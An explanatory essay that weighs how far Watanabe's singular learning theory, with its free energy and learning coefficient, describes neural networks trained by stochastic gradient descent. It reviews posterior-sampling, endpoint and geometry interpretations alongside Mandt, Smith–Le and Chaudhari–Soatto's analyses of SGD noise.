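# Does Bayesian learning theory describe neural networks trained by stochastic gradient descent?

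## What does the Bayesian theory say, and what does SGD do?

Singular learning theory is a mathematical theory of Bayesian inference, which starts from a probability distribution over the possible answers and revises it as data come in. Sumio Watanabe has developed it with his students and collaborators since the end of the twentieth century, using tools from algebraic geometry. It deals with models in which many different settings of the parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model, also called weights in a neural network) describe the data equally well. Neural networks are such models, because a great many settings of their weights can produce the same behaviour. Watanabe's theorems describe which settings a Bayesian should consider probable after seeing n examples, and how well the resulting predictions will do on new ones.

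Nobody trains a large network by Bayesian inference, because the calculation is infeasible. Engineers use stochastic gradient descent (SGD) or one of its variants. They compute the slope of the error on a small random batch of examples, move the parameters a short step downhill, and repeat. SGD maintains and returns a single setting of the parameters, not a distribution over them. Theorems about Bayesian inference therefore don't automatically apply to trained networks, and researchers disagree about how relevant they are, partly because they interpret the question differently.

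### The loss and the posterior

A Bayesian calculation needs a model that assigns probabilities to data. For a regression network, Wei, Murfet and colleagues, in *Deep Learning Is Singular, and That's Good* (2022), make the usual assumption that the observed value y equals the network's output f(x, w), for input x and parameters w, plus Gaussian noise of variance one. The probability density of y is then proportional to exp(−½‖y − f(x, w)‖²), and minus its logarithm is half the squared error plus a constant. Minimising squared error therefore means looking for the parameters that make the data most probable. A language model needs no such assumption about noise, because it already outputs a probability for each possible next fragment of text. Its training loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the fragment that actually came next.

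For n examples the loss is the average negative log-likelihood:

Lₙ(w) = −(1/n) Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, w)

The population loss L(w) is the average loss over everything the data source could produce, while the training loss Lₙ(w) is the average over the n training examples. Lₙ approaches L as n grows, but they are different functions. Watanabe's theory concerns the geometry of L, whereas SGD on a fixed dataset descends Lₙ.

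The Bayesian also needs a prior φ(w), a probability density that encodes which parameters are plausible before any data arrive. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior:

p(w | data) = φ(w) · exp(−n Lₙ(w)) / Z

where Z is whatever constant makes the total probability one. The factor n in the exponent does most of the work. With a thousand examples, a parameter whose loss is 0.01 higher than another's gets e⁻¹⁰ of the other's weight (about one part in 22,000) if the prior treats them alike. With a hundred examples it still gets more than a third.

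One can also multiply the log-likelihood by a constant β, which makes the exponent −βnLₙ(w) and gives a tempered posterior. At β = 0 this is the prior, at β = 1 it is the ordinary Bayesian posterior, and as β goes to infinity it concentrates on the best-fitting parameters. The vocabulary comes from physics, where β is the inverse of temperature, so a posterior with β above 1 is called "cold". Watanabe (2024), in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics*, matches n times the loss to a system's energy and the posterior to its equilibrium state.

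A Bayesian predicts by averaging the predictions of all parameter settings, weighted by their posterior probability. This average may not match the predictions of any single setting. Much of what the theory proves about prediction concerns either this average or parameters drawn at random from the posterior, and a single trained network is strictly speaking neither.

### The SGD update

One step of SGD is a subtraction:

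wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η gₜ, with gₜ = ∇Lₙ(wₜ) + ξₜ

Here η is the learning rate, gₜ is the gradient on a random batch of B examples, and ξₜ is the gradient noise, the difference between the batch's gradient and the gradient on all the data. The noise averages to zero. According to *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026), its covariance is roughly Σ(w)/B, where Σ(w) measures how much the gradients of single examples scatter around their mean at w. Bigger batches have less noise, and the amount and direction of the noise vary with w.

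No prior appears in this rule, and no normalising constant. Training starts from a random point and ends when somebody stops it.

SGD resembles Bayesian inference because of its noise. When the learning rate η is small, its steps approximate a continuous random motion that drifts down the gradient with noise proportional to the square root of η/B, where B is the batch size. The Langevin equation describes a similar motion, in which a particle slides down a potential while random kicks of constant strength hit it equally from all directions. The particle's position eventually settles into a distribution proportional to exp(−energy/temperature), which has exactly the form of a tempered posterior. Watanabe calls the Langevin equation "just equal to the steepest descent with random noise" in network learning. That is true of stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which adds Gaussian noise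 to each gradient step to sample from a posterior. Plain SGD's noise comes from the batches, so it need not be constant in strength or equal in all directions.

### Why networks are singular

Classical statistics assumes that a model meets two conditions. Different parameters must give different probability distributions, and the Fisher information matrix, which measures how fast the distribution changes as the parameters move, must be positive definite, so that moving the parameters in any direction changes the distribution. Statisticians call such a model regular. As data accumulate, the posterior of a regular model approaches a Gaussian around the best parameter and narrows.

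Singular models fail at least one of the conditions, and networks fail both. In a network of ReLU units (each passes its input on if the input is positive and outputs zero otherwise), doubling all the weights going into one unit and halving the weights coming out does not change the function the network computes. Wei and colleagues show that for feedforward ReLU networks the Fisher information matrix is degenerate at every nontrivial setting of the weights.

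The smallest useful example has two weights that enter only as a product, f(x) = abx. Suppose the true relation has slope zero, so that y is pure noise, and scale x so that its mean square is one. The excess of the population loss over its minimum is then

K(a, b) = ½ a²b²

which is zero whenever a = 0 or b = 0. The best parameters form a cross made of the two axes. At the point (3, 0) one can change a freely, while a change in b costs something: moving b to 0.1 raises the loss by 0.045. At the centre of the cross both directions are free to second order. Moving a and b both to 0.1 raises the loss by only 0.00005, nine hundred times less. Points like these, from which some directions leave the loss unchanged to second order, are degenerate, and the centre is more degenerate than the arms. No Gaussian bump resembles a cross.

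If the true slope were 1, the best parameters would satisfy ab = 1 and lie on a smooth curve, with one free direction everywhere and no crossing. The network is the same in both cases, but the shape of the optimal set depends on what there is to learn. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne and one of the theory's main advocates in deep learning, stressed this in his interview with Filan, *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*. Symmetries such as the ReLU rescaling exist all over parameter space and are, in his word, boring. The theory becomes interesting because different solutions to the same problem have different amounts of freedom. In *Math for AI Safety*, Levine (2026) gives the example of a weight matrix with a column of zeros, where the matching row of the preceding matrix can take any values without changing the network's output. A network with unused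 parts therefore has more freedom to change its parameters without affecting its output.

### The free energy formula

Take a region of parameter space and add up the unnormalised posterior weight in it. Minus the logarithm of the sum is the region's free energy:

F = −log ∫ φ(w) exp(−n Lₙ(w)) dw

Low free energy means much posterior weight. The integral is hopeless to compute directly for a network. Watanabe's central theorem gives its behaviour as n grows:

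F = n Lₙ(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a remainder that stays bounded

The first term measures fit, with w₀ the best parameter in the region. In the second, λ is the learning coefficient, the exponent with which the volume of nearly optimal parameters shrinks as the required fit becomes closer. A lower λ means a more degenerate region. The multiplicity m is a whole number that breaks ties between regions of equal λ, and its term grows very slowly with n (log log n is about 2.6 at a million examples). The bounded remainder includes the contribution of the region's prior probability.

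In a regular model with d parameters, λ is d/2 and m is 1. When the excess loss near a solution looks like a sum of d′ squares, with d′ smaller than d, λ is d′/2, half the number of directions that affect the loss. For the cross above, λ is ½, compared with 1 for a regular model with two parameters, and m is 2 at the centre and 1 along the arms.

Replacing d/2 with λ changes the theory's conclusion about large networks. The classical formula, known as the Bayesian information criterion, adds a complexity penalty of (d/2) log n. For a classifier with a million parameters and a million training images, the penalty is about 6.9 units of log-loss per image, three times the 2.3 lost by guessing uniformly among ten classes. Under this criterion, such a network would score worse than guessing however well it fit the data. Wei and colleagues point out that this argument against deep networks contains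 a mathematical error, because the approximation behind the criterion holds only for regular models. Under the theorem's conditions, λ also determines the expected error of the Bayesian average, which exceeds the unavoidable error by λ/n to leading order. This is why the theory attracts people who want to know why networks with far more parameters than examples generalise.

The theorem has conditions, and several of them pinch.

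- The sample size must be large. The formula is a statement about the limit, and the bounded remainder does not go away. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, call it a fundamental tension that one applies an asymptotic formula at finite n, and they settle the matter for their small network by experiment.
- The population loss must be analytic, meaning that a power series describes it near every point, and the parameters must lie in a bounded, closed set. ReLU networks have kinks. Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, allows some slack, since an analytic function times any positive function will do, but Chen and colleagues still met solutions in their toy network at which the loss is not analytic.
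- In the standard version some parameter setting must reproduce the true distribution exactly. Where none does, the proof needs a further condition that ties the variance of the log-likelihood ratio to its mean.
- The weights in the integral must be posterior weights. Learning rate, starting point and number of steps appear nowhere in it.

The restriction to log-likelihood matters least. According to *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (2026), the analysis extends to general loss functions, but it remains asymptotic and often requires verifying technical conditions after a change of coordinates.

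### Low loss against low λ

Chen and colleagues apply the formula separately to different regions of one network's parameter space. Each region has its own best loss and its own λ, called the local learning coefficient. A region's share of the posterior is proportional to e⁻ᶠ, where F is its free energy, and the regions' relative shares change with n.

Murfet's illustration to Filan shows how. Near one solution the loss looks like a sum of ten squares, so ten parameters matter and λ is 5. Near another it looks like a sum of eight squares, two parameters are free, and λ is 4. Call ΔL the extra loss of the eight-square solution. Up to a constant factor, the odds in its favour are

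n · exp(−n ΔL)

If the two solutions fit equally well, ΔL is zero and the odds in favour of the more degenerate one grow in proportion to n. If the more degenerate solution fits even slightly worse, it can still hold most of the posterior's weight at smaller n, but the exponential factor eventually dominates and the posterior moves to the more accurate solution. The posterior's mass therefore tends to jump, at some critical sample size, from a region of higher loss and lower λ to one of lower loss and higher λ. The theory calls this jump a phase transition. How much the constant factor matters is an empirical question, and Murfet concedes that it was not negligible in the toy network at the sample sizes his group used.

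In the Bayesian theory, learning means that the number of examples, n, increases, whereas in SGD it usually means that training continues, often by repeatedly using the same n examples. The free energy formula has no variable for training time, so using it to interpret a training curve requires an assumption about how training steps relate to samples.

### Three meanings of "describes"

The strongest claim, the sampling claim, is that SGD samples from the posterior, perhaps a tempered one. If it held, every theorem would carry over, though the one about prediction error would require averaging over many training runs. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) defends a version of this claim. It argues that SGD with a constant learning rate has a stationary distribution, which no longer changes once SGD reaches it, and that a suitable learning rate and batch size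 make this distribution approximate a posterior. Mingard (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, defends a version about functions instead of parameters. Across a range of architectures and datasets, the probability that SGD ends at a given function correlated "remarkably well" with the function's posterior probability, though differences remained that depended on the training settings. Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, argue for a tempered posterior that holds only locally and accounts for which regions SGD can reach.

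Defenders of the Bayesian theory themselves state a condition that casts doubt on whether it describes SGD. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) derives the match between SGD and Langevin sampling by assuming that the gradient noise is the same everywhere and equal in all directions, which *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* treats as a special case. Murfet does not base his case on the sampling claim. He told Filan that the step from the posterior to SGD currently has no rigorous justification, and that he doubts anyone will ever model the posterior of a very large network accurately.

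The endpoint claim is weaker. It requires only that SGD end up where the free energy predicts the posterior mass will gather, and ideally pass through the same regions on the way. SGD need not reproduce the posterior's probabilities. Chen and colleagues hypothesize that Bayesian transitions between the same regions underlie the sudden transitions seen in training. They also say that the two kinds of transition have no necessary relation, because the regions involved in a Bayesian transition may be far apart or separated by a high loss barrier. Later users of the theory are similarly cautious. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes the free energy account as verified for Bayesian learning in small models but only "conjecturally related" to stages in SGD training. Levine considers it a central open question whether the theory's geometry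 predicts the solutions that gradient descent selects. Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, sees little reason to expect in advance that a local search like SGD would favour singular solutions, but acknowledges growing evidence that it does.

The geometry claim does not use the posterior to describe training. The loss function has the same flat directions and crossings under SGD as under Bayesian learning, and these may influence SGD through a different mechanism. Larsson proves a result of this type for noise that is equal in all directions, in the limit of small learning rates. He derives a candidate for the motion along the set of zero-loss parameters, and this motion heads toward parts with a lower local learning coefficient. He has not proved that the process converges to this candidate, and his result concerns the loss on a fixed sample,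 whereas Watanabe's theory concerns the population loss.

The geometry claim is also the one most current practice relies on. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026), for example, takes a parameter that training has reached, puts a Gaussian prior around it, and samples nearby to learn how the loss behaves there. This method does not require SGD to have chosen the point as a Bayesian would. Murfet argued to Filan that the local learning coefficient makes sense in this way, as a fact about how the loss changes when one perturbs the weights, and that if it keeps lining up with structure inside networks, the missing proof about SGD will come to seem of little practical importance. Filan questioned what one gains from this, since degeneracy is a property of parameters, and whether it explains anything about a network's behaviour depends on how parameters translate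 into functions. Murfet was not certain that the phases his group sees in small networks matter in very large ones. The geometry claim is the easiest of the three to support, but it takes the least from Watanabe's theorems. A network can have a measurable λ at the point where SGD stopped even if λ/n is not its prediction error and SGD did not trade loss against λ to get there.

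## What does the learning coefficient measure when nothing Bayesian is computed?

In the free energy formula, the learning coefficient λ multiplies log n. One can also define it from the loss alone, without a sample or a posterior, and the geometry claim relies on this second definition.

### Volume near a minimum

Take a parameter w* where the population loss has a local minimum, and a small ball around it in which no parameter has lower loss. For a tolerance ε, let V(ε) be the volume of the parameters in the ball whose loss exceeds the minimum by less than ε. Watanabe proved that for analytic losses this volume shrinks in a particular way as ε goes to zero:

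V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

The exponent λ is a positive rational number, the multiplicity m is a whole number, and c is a constant. Watanabe defined λ for a model's whole parameter space. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) restricted the definition to the neighbourhood of one minimum, because nobody can expect to find the global minima of a large network.

A model with one parameter w between −1 and 1 shows how the exponent works. If the loss is w², it is below 0.0001 when w is within 0.01 of zero, which is 1% of the interval. If the loss is w⁴, it is below 0.0001 when w is within 0.1 of zero, which is 10%. Lowering the tolerance to 0.000001 reduces these shares to 0.1% and about 3.2%. For a tolerance ε, the shares are ε^(1/2) and ε^(1/4), so the learning coefficient λ is ½ for w² and ¼ for w⁴.

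Lau and colleagues also express this in bits of information. Singling out 1% of an interval takes about 6.6 bits, and 10% takes about 3.3. Each halving of the tolerance takes λ more bits (half a bit for w², a quarter for w⁴), so the parameter needs less precision when λ is low.

The logarithm appears with two parameters and the loss x²y² on the square from −1 to 1, which is the cross-shaped example from the previous section up to a factor of ½. The loss is below ε when |xy| is below δ = √ε. If |x| is below δ, every y qualifies, which gives a share of δ. If |x| is larger, y must lie within δ/|x| of zero, and adding up these slices gives δ · log(1/δ). The total share is

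√ε · (1 + ½ log(1/ε))

At ε = 0.0001 the fraction for the cross is 5.6%, against 1% for w². At ε = 0.00000001 it is 0.10%, against 0.01%. Both have exponent ½, but the ratio between them grows as ε shrinks because the cross has multiplicity 2.

The definition leaves out the constant c, which reflects how steep the valley is. The loss 100,000,000 · w⁴ has λ = ¼, yet at ε = 0.0001 only 0.1% of the interval qualifies, a tenth of the share for w². The quartic valley has more low-loss volume only once ε falls below 0.00000001. A lower λ guarantees more volume when ε is small enough, but λ alone does not determine how small ε must be.

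### Why counting flat directions is not enough

The learning coefficient λ can sometimes be found by computing the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives of the loss) at the minimum, counting the directions with positive curvature, and taking half. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, give the example (u + v)², where raising u and lowering v by the same amount changes nothing, so only one direction matters and λ is ½. They prove that λ is half the number of constrained directions whenever that number, measured by how the network's predictions respond to small changes in the weights, is the same at all nearby points.

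The count is wrong where that condition fails. The loss w⁴ has zero curvature at its minimum, so the count gives λ = 0 when the true value is ¼. At the centre of the cross it also gives 0, when the true value is ½, because no direction there affects the predictions to first order. Everywhere else on the arms, one direction does.

Weighting each direction only partly repairs the count, because λ also depends on how the directions combine. According to *Measuring Dead Directions* (2026), a direction along which the loss rises as the 2k-th power contributes 1/(2k), which gives ½ for a quadratic and ¼ for a quartic. If the loss is a sum, x² + y⁴, the contributions add up to ¾. If it is a product, x²y⁴, λ is the smallest contribution, ¼, as Lau and colleagues illustrate. The general method, called resolution of singularities, is to find new coordinates in which the loss becomes a product of powers.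 It is usually intractable for networks. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives an algorithm that computes λ exactly for any polynomial loss in two variables, which indicates how far exact methods are from handling a network with millions of parameters.

### Changing the coordinates or the prior

Measuring a weight in different units changes the volume of every region and the curvature of the loss, but it doesn't change the exponent λ. Lau and colleagues prove this for any smooth change of coordinates with a smooth inverse. Close to the minimum, such a change multiplies volumes by a factor that lies between two positive constants. The new V(ε) therefore lies between two fixed multiples of the old one, so it has the same exponent. The ReLU rescaling from the previous section is a change of this kind. Lau and colleagues note that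 it can make a minimum look sharper or flatter at will, which undermines measures of flatness based on the Hessian.

By the same argument, λ stays the same if parameters are weighted by a smooth prior density instead of counted equally, as long as the density is positive at w*, because it then lies between two positive constants nearby. λ can change if the density is zero at w*. For example, with a density proportional to w², the share of parameters for which the loss w² is below ε becomes ε^(3/2), so the exponent rises from ½ to 3/2.

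The learning coefficient λ is a property of the loss surface, which depends on the architecture and the data. It measures how precisely the network's weights must be set, which may not match how simple the resulting function is.

### Measuring λ around trained weights

Nobody can measure volumes directly in a space of a million dimensions, so the usual method estimates the learning coefficient λ from an average loss. If w is drawn at random with probability density proportional to exp(−τL(w)), where L is the excess loss, then τ times the average of L approaches λ as τ grows. This is easy to check in one dimension, where the average is 1/(2τ) for L(w) = w² and 1/(4τ) for L(w) = w⁴, giving λ = ½ and λ = ¼.

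Lau and colleagues turn this into an estimator. They start at the trained weights w* and draw nearby weights w with probability proportional to

exp(−nβ Lₙ(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²)

The first term favours low training loss, with β set to 1/log n as Watanabe's theory recommends. The second is a quadratic pull toward w*, whose strength γ keeps the draws local. The estimate is

λ̂ = nβ · (average of Lₙ over the draws − Lₙ(w*))

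With a million examples, nβ is about 72,000, so an average rise in loss of 0.001 gives an estimate of about 72. The draws come from running SGLD with the pull toward w* added to each step. The average leaves out the early part of the run, before the loss levels off.

Estimates of λ can be tested on deep linear networks, which have many layers but no nonlinearity, because a formula for their λ exists. Lau and colleagues built several hundred of these networks at random, with up to 100 million parameters, and the estimates followed the formula closely. The formula gives the lowest λ among a network's optimal parameters, which is only a lower bound for a randomly chosen one. For a stricter test, Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, constructed parameters whose own λ they could compute. Plain SGLD gave accurate estimates at typical optimal parameters of small networks but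 consistently underestimated λ at the most degenerate ones. In networks of 10 million parameters, the step sizes that brought its average error close to zero also made a significant fraction of the runs diverge. A variant that adapts the step size to each weight did better.

No theorem guarantees that any of these samplers works here. Hitchcock and Hoogland point out that the existing convergence proofs assume limits on how fast the gradient can grow away from a minimum, and that deep linear networks with two or more layers violate those limits. Watanabe's result about the estimator also assumes a posterior confined to a bounded region, but the quadratic pull only makes distant draws less likely. Lau and colleagues conjecture that the pull does not change λ under suitable conditions on γ, but leave the proof to future work.

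Estimates of the learning coefficient can also fail for large language models. Ji and colleagues studied Pythia-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters and 154 public training checkpoints. With the usual pull toward the trained weights, the draws moved each weight by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions, so they no longer described the neighbourhood of the trained weights. When the pull was strong enough to prevent this, the estimate reflected only the pull.

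Ji and colleagues also show that, for a purely quadratic loss, a direction with curvature μ contributes ½ · s/(1 + s) to the estimate, where s = nβμ/γ. A strongly curved direction counts as about ½ and a nearly flat one as about 0, but a direction with s = 1 counts as ¼, the same as a quartic direction. The estimate is thus closer to a count of the directions that matter at a chosen resolution than to a limiting exponent. To separate the effect of curvature from other effects, they compute what the quadratic approximation would give on the same draws and treat the difference as the part that curvature does not explain.

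The reliability of the estimate also depends on how much of the network is measured. *Measuring Dead Directions* reports a λ estimate of 157 ± 57 for a whole network, using sampler settings that did not transfer well to it, and 147 ± 2 for one block of the same network. For a single dead unit, the estimate was negative, which is impossible for the true λ, and no sampler setting corrected this.

### The local posterior as an instrument

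Lau and colleagues sample from a tempered posterior with a Gaussian prior centred on w*. A Bayesian would not choose this prior before seeing the data, because its centre comes from training on them. The prior is there to keep the samples near w*.

The geometry claim is a modest defence of using the theory on trained networks. A researcher can sample around the weights that SGD produced without asking how SGD reached them. The estimate at those weights depends on the data and the sampler's settings, not on SGD's learning rate or batch size. Lau and colleagues' test on linear networks illustrates this, because half of it involved no training. They estimated λ at weights they had drawn at random and used to generate the data, then estimated it at weights found by SGD, with similar accuracy.

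Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, wrote that λ has an interpretation in terms of information that makes sense "without any of the machinery of Bayesian statistics". More recent papers differ in how much they claim. Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025), in *The Loss Kernel*, call the density a "probe distribution" and say they want to interpret the particular solution that training found. They start from the set of weights with nearly the same loss as w*, smooth its sharp boundary so that they can sample from it, and add a pull toward w*. They then note that the result is equivalent to a tempered posterior. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) goes a little further. It treats the neighbourhood of each point on the training path as a "local Bayesian model" and studies the network through it. Ji and colleagues claim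 less. They measure how far the predictions drift from those of the checkpoint itself, which makes the checkpoint a minimum even if training had not finished.

Other papers describe λ in terms closer to the original theory. *Patterning* (2026) describes it as the complexity that determines which algorithm the posterior favours among solutions of equal loss. This is correct for the posterior but does not address SGD. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) says the local coefficient has the advantage of giving local geometric information while it "still encodes information about the statistical properties of the model". The modest defence is not enough to support the quoted claim, because the theorems connecting λ to statistical performance are about Bayesian prediction.

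Measurements of local geometry have been checked against independent evidence, with encouraging but mixed results. Adam and colleagues trained a small transformer on addition and division modulo 97, and sampling around the final weights separated the two tasks. The physical-data work measured a related quantity, how the local posterior responds to a change in the data, in a transformer learning to generate grids with a connected path from bottom to top. The results suggested that sparsely filled grids would make this easier to learn, and networks retrained on more of them did learn it faster. Ji and colleagues intervened on Pythia-1B to identify the parts that match brackets. They then compared the local geometry of all 144 attention heads and feed-forward blocks with how much removing each one affected the predictions. Between neighbouring checkpoints, changes in total curvature and changes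 in this effect had a correlation of about 0.51, but most of that reflected a trend shared across the whole model.

### What the defence leaves unproved

None of this shows that λ influences where SGD goes. A valley's share of the posterior depends on its volume, but SGD follows a single path, and the valley's volume affects that path only if SGD's dynamics respond to it. Lau and colleagues say in a footnote that λ's role in determining which solutions are favored is rigorously established only for Bayesian learning, and that they "suspect" it applies to SGD.

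They trained ResNet18, an image classifier, on CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs, varying one setting of SGD at a time and repeating each run with five random seeds. Larger learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum were each associated with lower estimates of the learning coefficient λ and higher test accuracy, even though most runs reached a training loss of nearly zero. The true λ of such a network is unknown, so only comparisons between the estimates are meaningful. The result shows that the settings of SGD affect the geometry of the loss around the final weights. It doesn't show that SGD responds to λ itself, because a large learning rate might, for example, favour low curvature and reduce λ as a side effect.

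The link between λ and generalisation is also unsettled, and the same experiment can't settle it, since changing the learning rate may improve accuracy and lower λ by separate routes. Lau and colleagues say it is unknown whether the connection holds outside the Bayesian setting. Part of the problem is that V(ε) compares each parameter's loss with the loss at w*, however high that is, so a network stuck at a poor solution can have a very low λ. Watanabe's λ/n avoids this because it is an excess over the best achievable loss. If a classifier trained on 50,000 images had λ = 1,000, the formula would put the Bayesian average's log-loss 0.02 per image above that best loss. No theorem yet gives the corresponding figure for the single network that SGD returns.

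## Is the long-run distribution of SGD a Bayesian posterior?

SGD samples approximately from the Bayesian posterior near a simple enough minimum, if the learning rate is right. Stephan Mandt, Matthew Hoffman and David Blei showed this in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, and the assumptions their argument needs help explain what goes wrong in deep networks.

### One weight in a quadratic valley

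Suppose a model has a single weight w and its training loss is ½aw², so that a is the curvature. Suppose also that the gradient noise has the same variance everywhere, c for a single example and therefore c/B for a batch of B examples. One step of SGD is then

wₜ₊₁ = (1 − ηa) wₜ − η ξₜ

The factor 1 − ηa pulls w toward the minimum at zero, and the noise ξₜ kicks it away again. If v is the variance of w over many runs, one step turns it into (1 − ηa)²v + η²c/B. Pull and kicks balance when this equals v, which gives

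v = ηc / (aB(2 − ηa)) ≈ ηc / (2aB)

The approximation is good when ηa is small. With a flat prior, the posterior is proportional to exp(−½naw²), a Gaussian with variance 1/(na). The two variances agree when

η = 2B / (nc)

With 1,000 examples, batches of 10 and c = 1, this learning rate is 0.02.

The learning rate at which SGD matches the posterior depends on the noise but not on the curvature. At any other learning rate, SGD still settles into a distribution centred on the minimum, with the variance of a tempered posterior whose β is 2B/(ηnc). In one dimension, then, the wrong learning rate changes only the temperature.

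Mandt and colleagues model SGD on any number of weights as an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process, a continuous-time random walk with a pull toward the centre. They assume that the steps are small enough to approximate continuous motion, that batch noise is Gaussian with the same covariance throughout the region SGD visits, and that the loss is quadratic with positive curvature in every direction. The long-run distribution is then Gaussian. It is closest to the posterior in KL divergence, a standard measure of mismatch between distributions, when η = 2Bd/(n · tr C), where d is the number of weights, C is the covariance of single-example gradients and tr C is the sum of the variances on its diagonal.

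They checked the prediction on linear and logistic regression. For a linear model of wine quality, the covariance they measured along SGD's path closely matched the formula. These models have one minimum and no hidden layers, so the check confirms the calculation in the setting it assumes. The same calculation applies to SGLD, the sampler behind most estimates of λ. With a fixed step size, SGLD spreads slightly too widely because the batch noise adds to the noise that the algorithm deliberately injects.

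### The ratio η/B as a temperature

The valley need not be quadratic if the noise has equal strength in all directions and at all points. SGD with small steps is then a Langevin motion, and for any loss that keeps the weights from wandering off, its long-run distribution is proportional to

exp(−Lₙ(w)/T), with T = ηc / (2B)

Doubling the learning rate η doubles the temperature T, and doubling the batch size B halves it. This relationship is central to Samuel Smith and Quoc Le's *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*. They use the summed loss instead of the average, so their "noise scale" for n training examples is ηn/B. Momentum with coefficient m divides the noise scale by 1 − m, so the common setting of 0.9 makes it ten times larger.

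If SGD were Langevin motion, its long-run probability of being in a particular basin would equal that basin's probability under the tempered posterior. Smith and Le use this to explain why small batches often generalise better. They argue that the gradient drives SGD toward deep minima and the noise drives it toward broad ones, so some intermediate noise level should work best.

They trained a network with 800 hidden units on 1,000 handwritten digits, and test accuracy did peak at an intermediate batch size. The best batch size grew in proportion to the learning rate across two orders of magnitude, and in proportion to the size of the training set once that passed about 20,000 images.

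These experiments are good evidence that η/B sets the strength of the noise, but weak evidence that the long-run distribution is a posterior, because the same scaling follows whenever the learning rate and batch size affect that distribution only through their ratio, whatever the shape of the noise. Chaudhari and Soatto (2017), in *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference, converges to limit cycles*, derive the same scaling from a theory in which SGD does not sample from the posterior.

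### When the noise follows the curvature

Gradient noise should be unequal even in a model whose probabilities are right. Take linear regression with one weight, f(x) = wx. The gradient from one example is −x(y − wx). If the residual y − wx at the best w is random noise of variance one, the variance of this gradient is the mean of x², which is also the curvature of the loss. With many weights, the covariance of single-example gradients at the best parameter likewise equals the Hessian when the model's probabilities are right. Deep networks meet this condition only roughly at best, but theorists often model the noise as proportional to the Hessian, as in some of the work that *Is Stochastic Gradient Descent Effective?* (2025) reviews.

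When c = a, the curvature cancels from the variance formula for each direction, and SGD's distribution is a circle with variance η/(2B) in every direction. The posterior is still a long ellipse, with variance 1/(na), which is large where the loss is flat and small where it is steep.

For two weights with curvatures 100 and 1, the posterior variances are 0.01/n and 1/n. At the learning rate given by Mandt and colleagues' formula, SGD has a variance of about 0.02/n in both directions, which is twice the posterior variance in the steep direction and one-fiftieth of it in the flat direction. Changing the learning rate scales both SGD variances by the same factor, so no temperature fixes the mismatch.

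This affects estimates of the learning coefficient λ. Under the posterior, each direction adds 1/(2n) to the average excess loss regardless of its curvature, so n times the average gives λ = d/2 in a regular model. Under SGD with noise proportional to the Hessian, the average excess loss is η/(4B) times the sum of the curvatures. In the example, both averages happen to equal 1/n, but under SGD the steep direction contributes 99% of the total. The size of the training loss fluctuations under SGD therefore depends on the sum of the curvatures rather than the number of directions.

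Under Mandt and colleagues' assumptions, multiplying each gradient by (2B/n)C⁻¹ makes the long-run distribution of SGD exactly the posterior. For a network with a million weights, however, C has a trillion entries. They call using the full matrix impractical for large models and suggest using only its diagonal, which no longer guarantees an exact match.

### Steady currents

A probability distribution can stay constant over time in two ways. In thermal equilibrium, no net probability flows between any two states, a condition called detailed balance. Probability can also circulate without changing the distribution, as water in a stirred cup keeps moving while its surface holds a steady shape.

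Chaudhari and Soatto argue that SGD on deep networks keeps moving in loops. They start from the continuous-time equation with a general noise covariance D(w) and define a function Φ by writing the long-run density as exp(−Φ(w)/T), where T is now η/(2B) because D already includes the size of the noise. They find that Φ equals the training loss only when the noise is equal in all directions and at all points. Otherwise, one part of the motion goes downhill on Φ, and a leftover force j pushes the weights along surfaces of constant Φ, so the most likely paths are closed loops. The argument assumes that a unique long-run distribution exists and that j neither spreads probability out nor concentrates it.

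Chaudhari and Soatto describe this as Bayesian-style inference with a uniform prior and a different loss. The claim is weaker than it sounds, because any positive density equals exp(−Φ/T) for some Φ. Watanabe's λ describes the geometry of the original loss, and Φ need not have the same exponent at a degenerate minimum.

They also infer that j is nonzero whenever the noise is unequal across directions, which is too strong. In a quadratic valley the currents vanish if the noise and the curvature have the same axes, as they do when the noise is proportional to the Hessian. The circular distribution in the two-weight example has no currents, but it still isn't the posterior.

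Chaudhari and Soatto computed the noise covariance in small networks trained on handwritten digits and on photographs, and found that its rank was between 0.3% and 2% of the number of weights. A rank this low rules out equal noise in all directions, though some shortfall is unavoidable because n example gradients can differ from their mean in at most n − 1 directions. The eigenvalues barely changed between 20% of the way through training and the end, and Chaudhari and Soatto conclude that the covariance is roughly constant. This is only partial support for constant noise, since a matrix's eigenvectors can change while its eigenvalues stay the same.

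To test for the loops, they trained a small network on digits shrunk to 7 × 7 pixels for 100,000 passes through the data and discarded the first 1,000 passes. Independent random steps would have made the weight changes equally strong at every frequency. Instead, the changes had extra slow components and correlations that lasted over very long intervals, and the full gradient shrank only about threefold.

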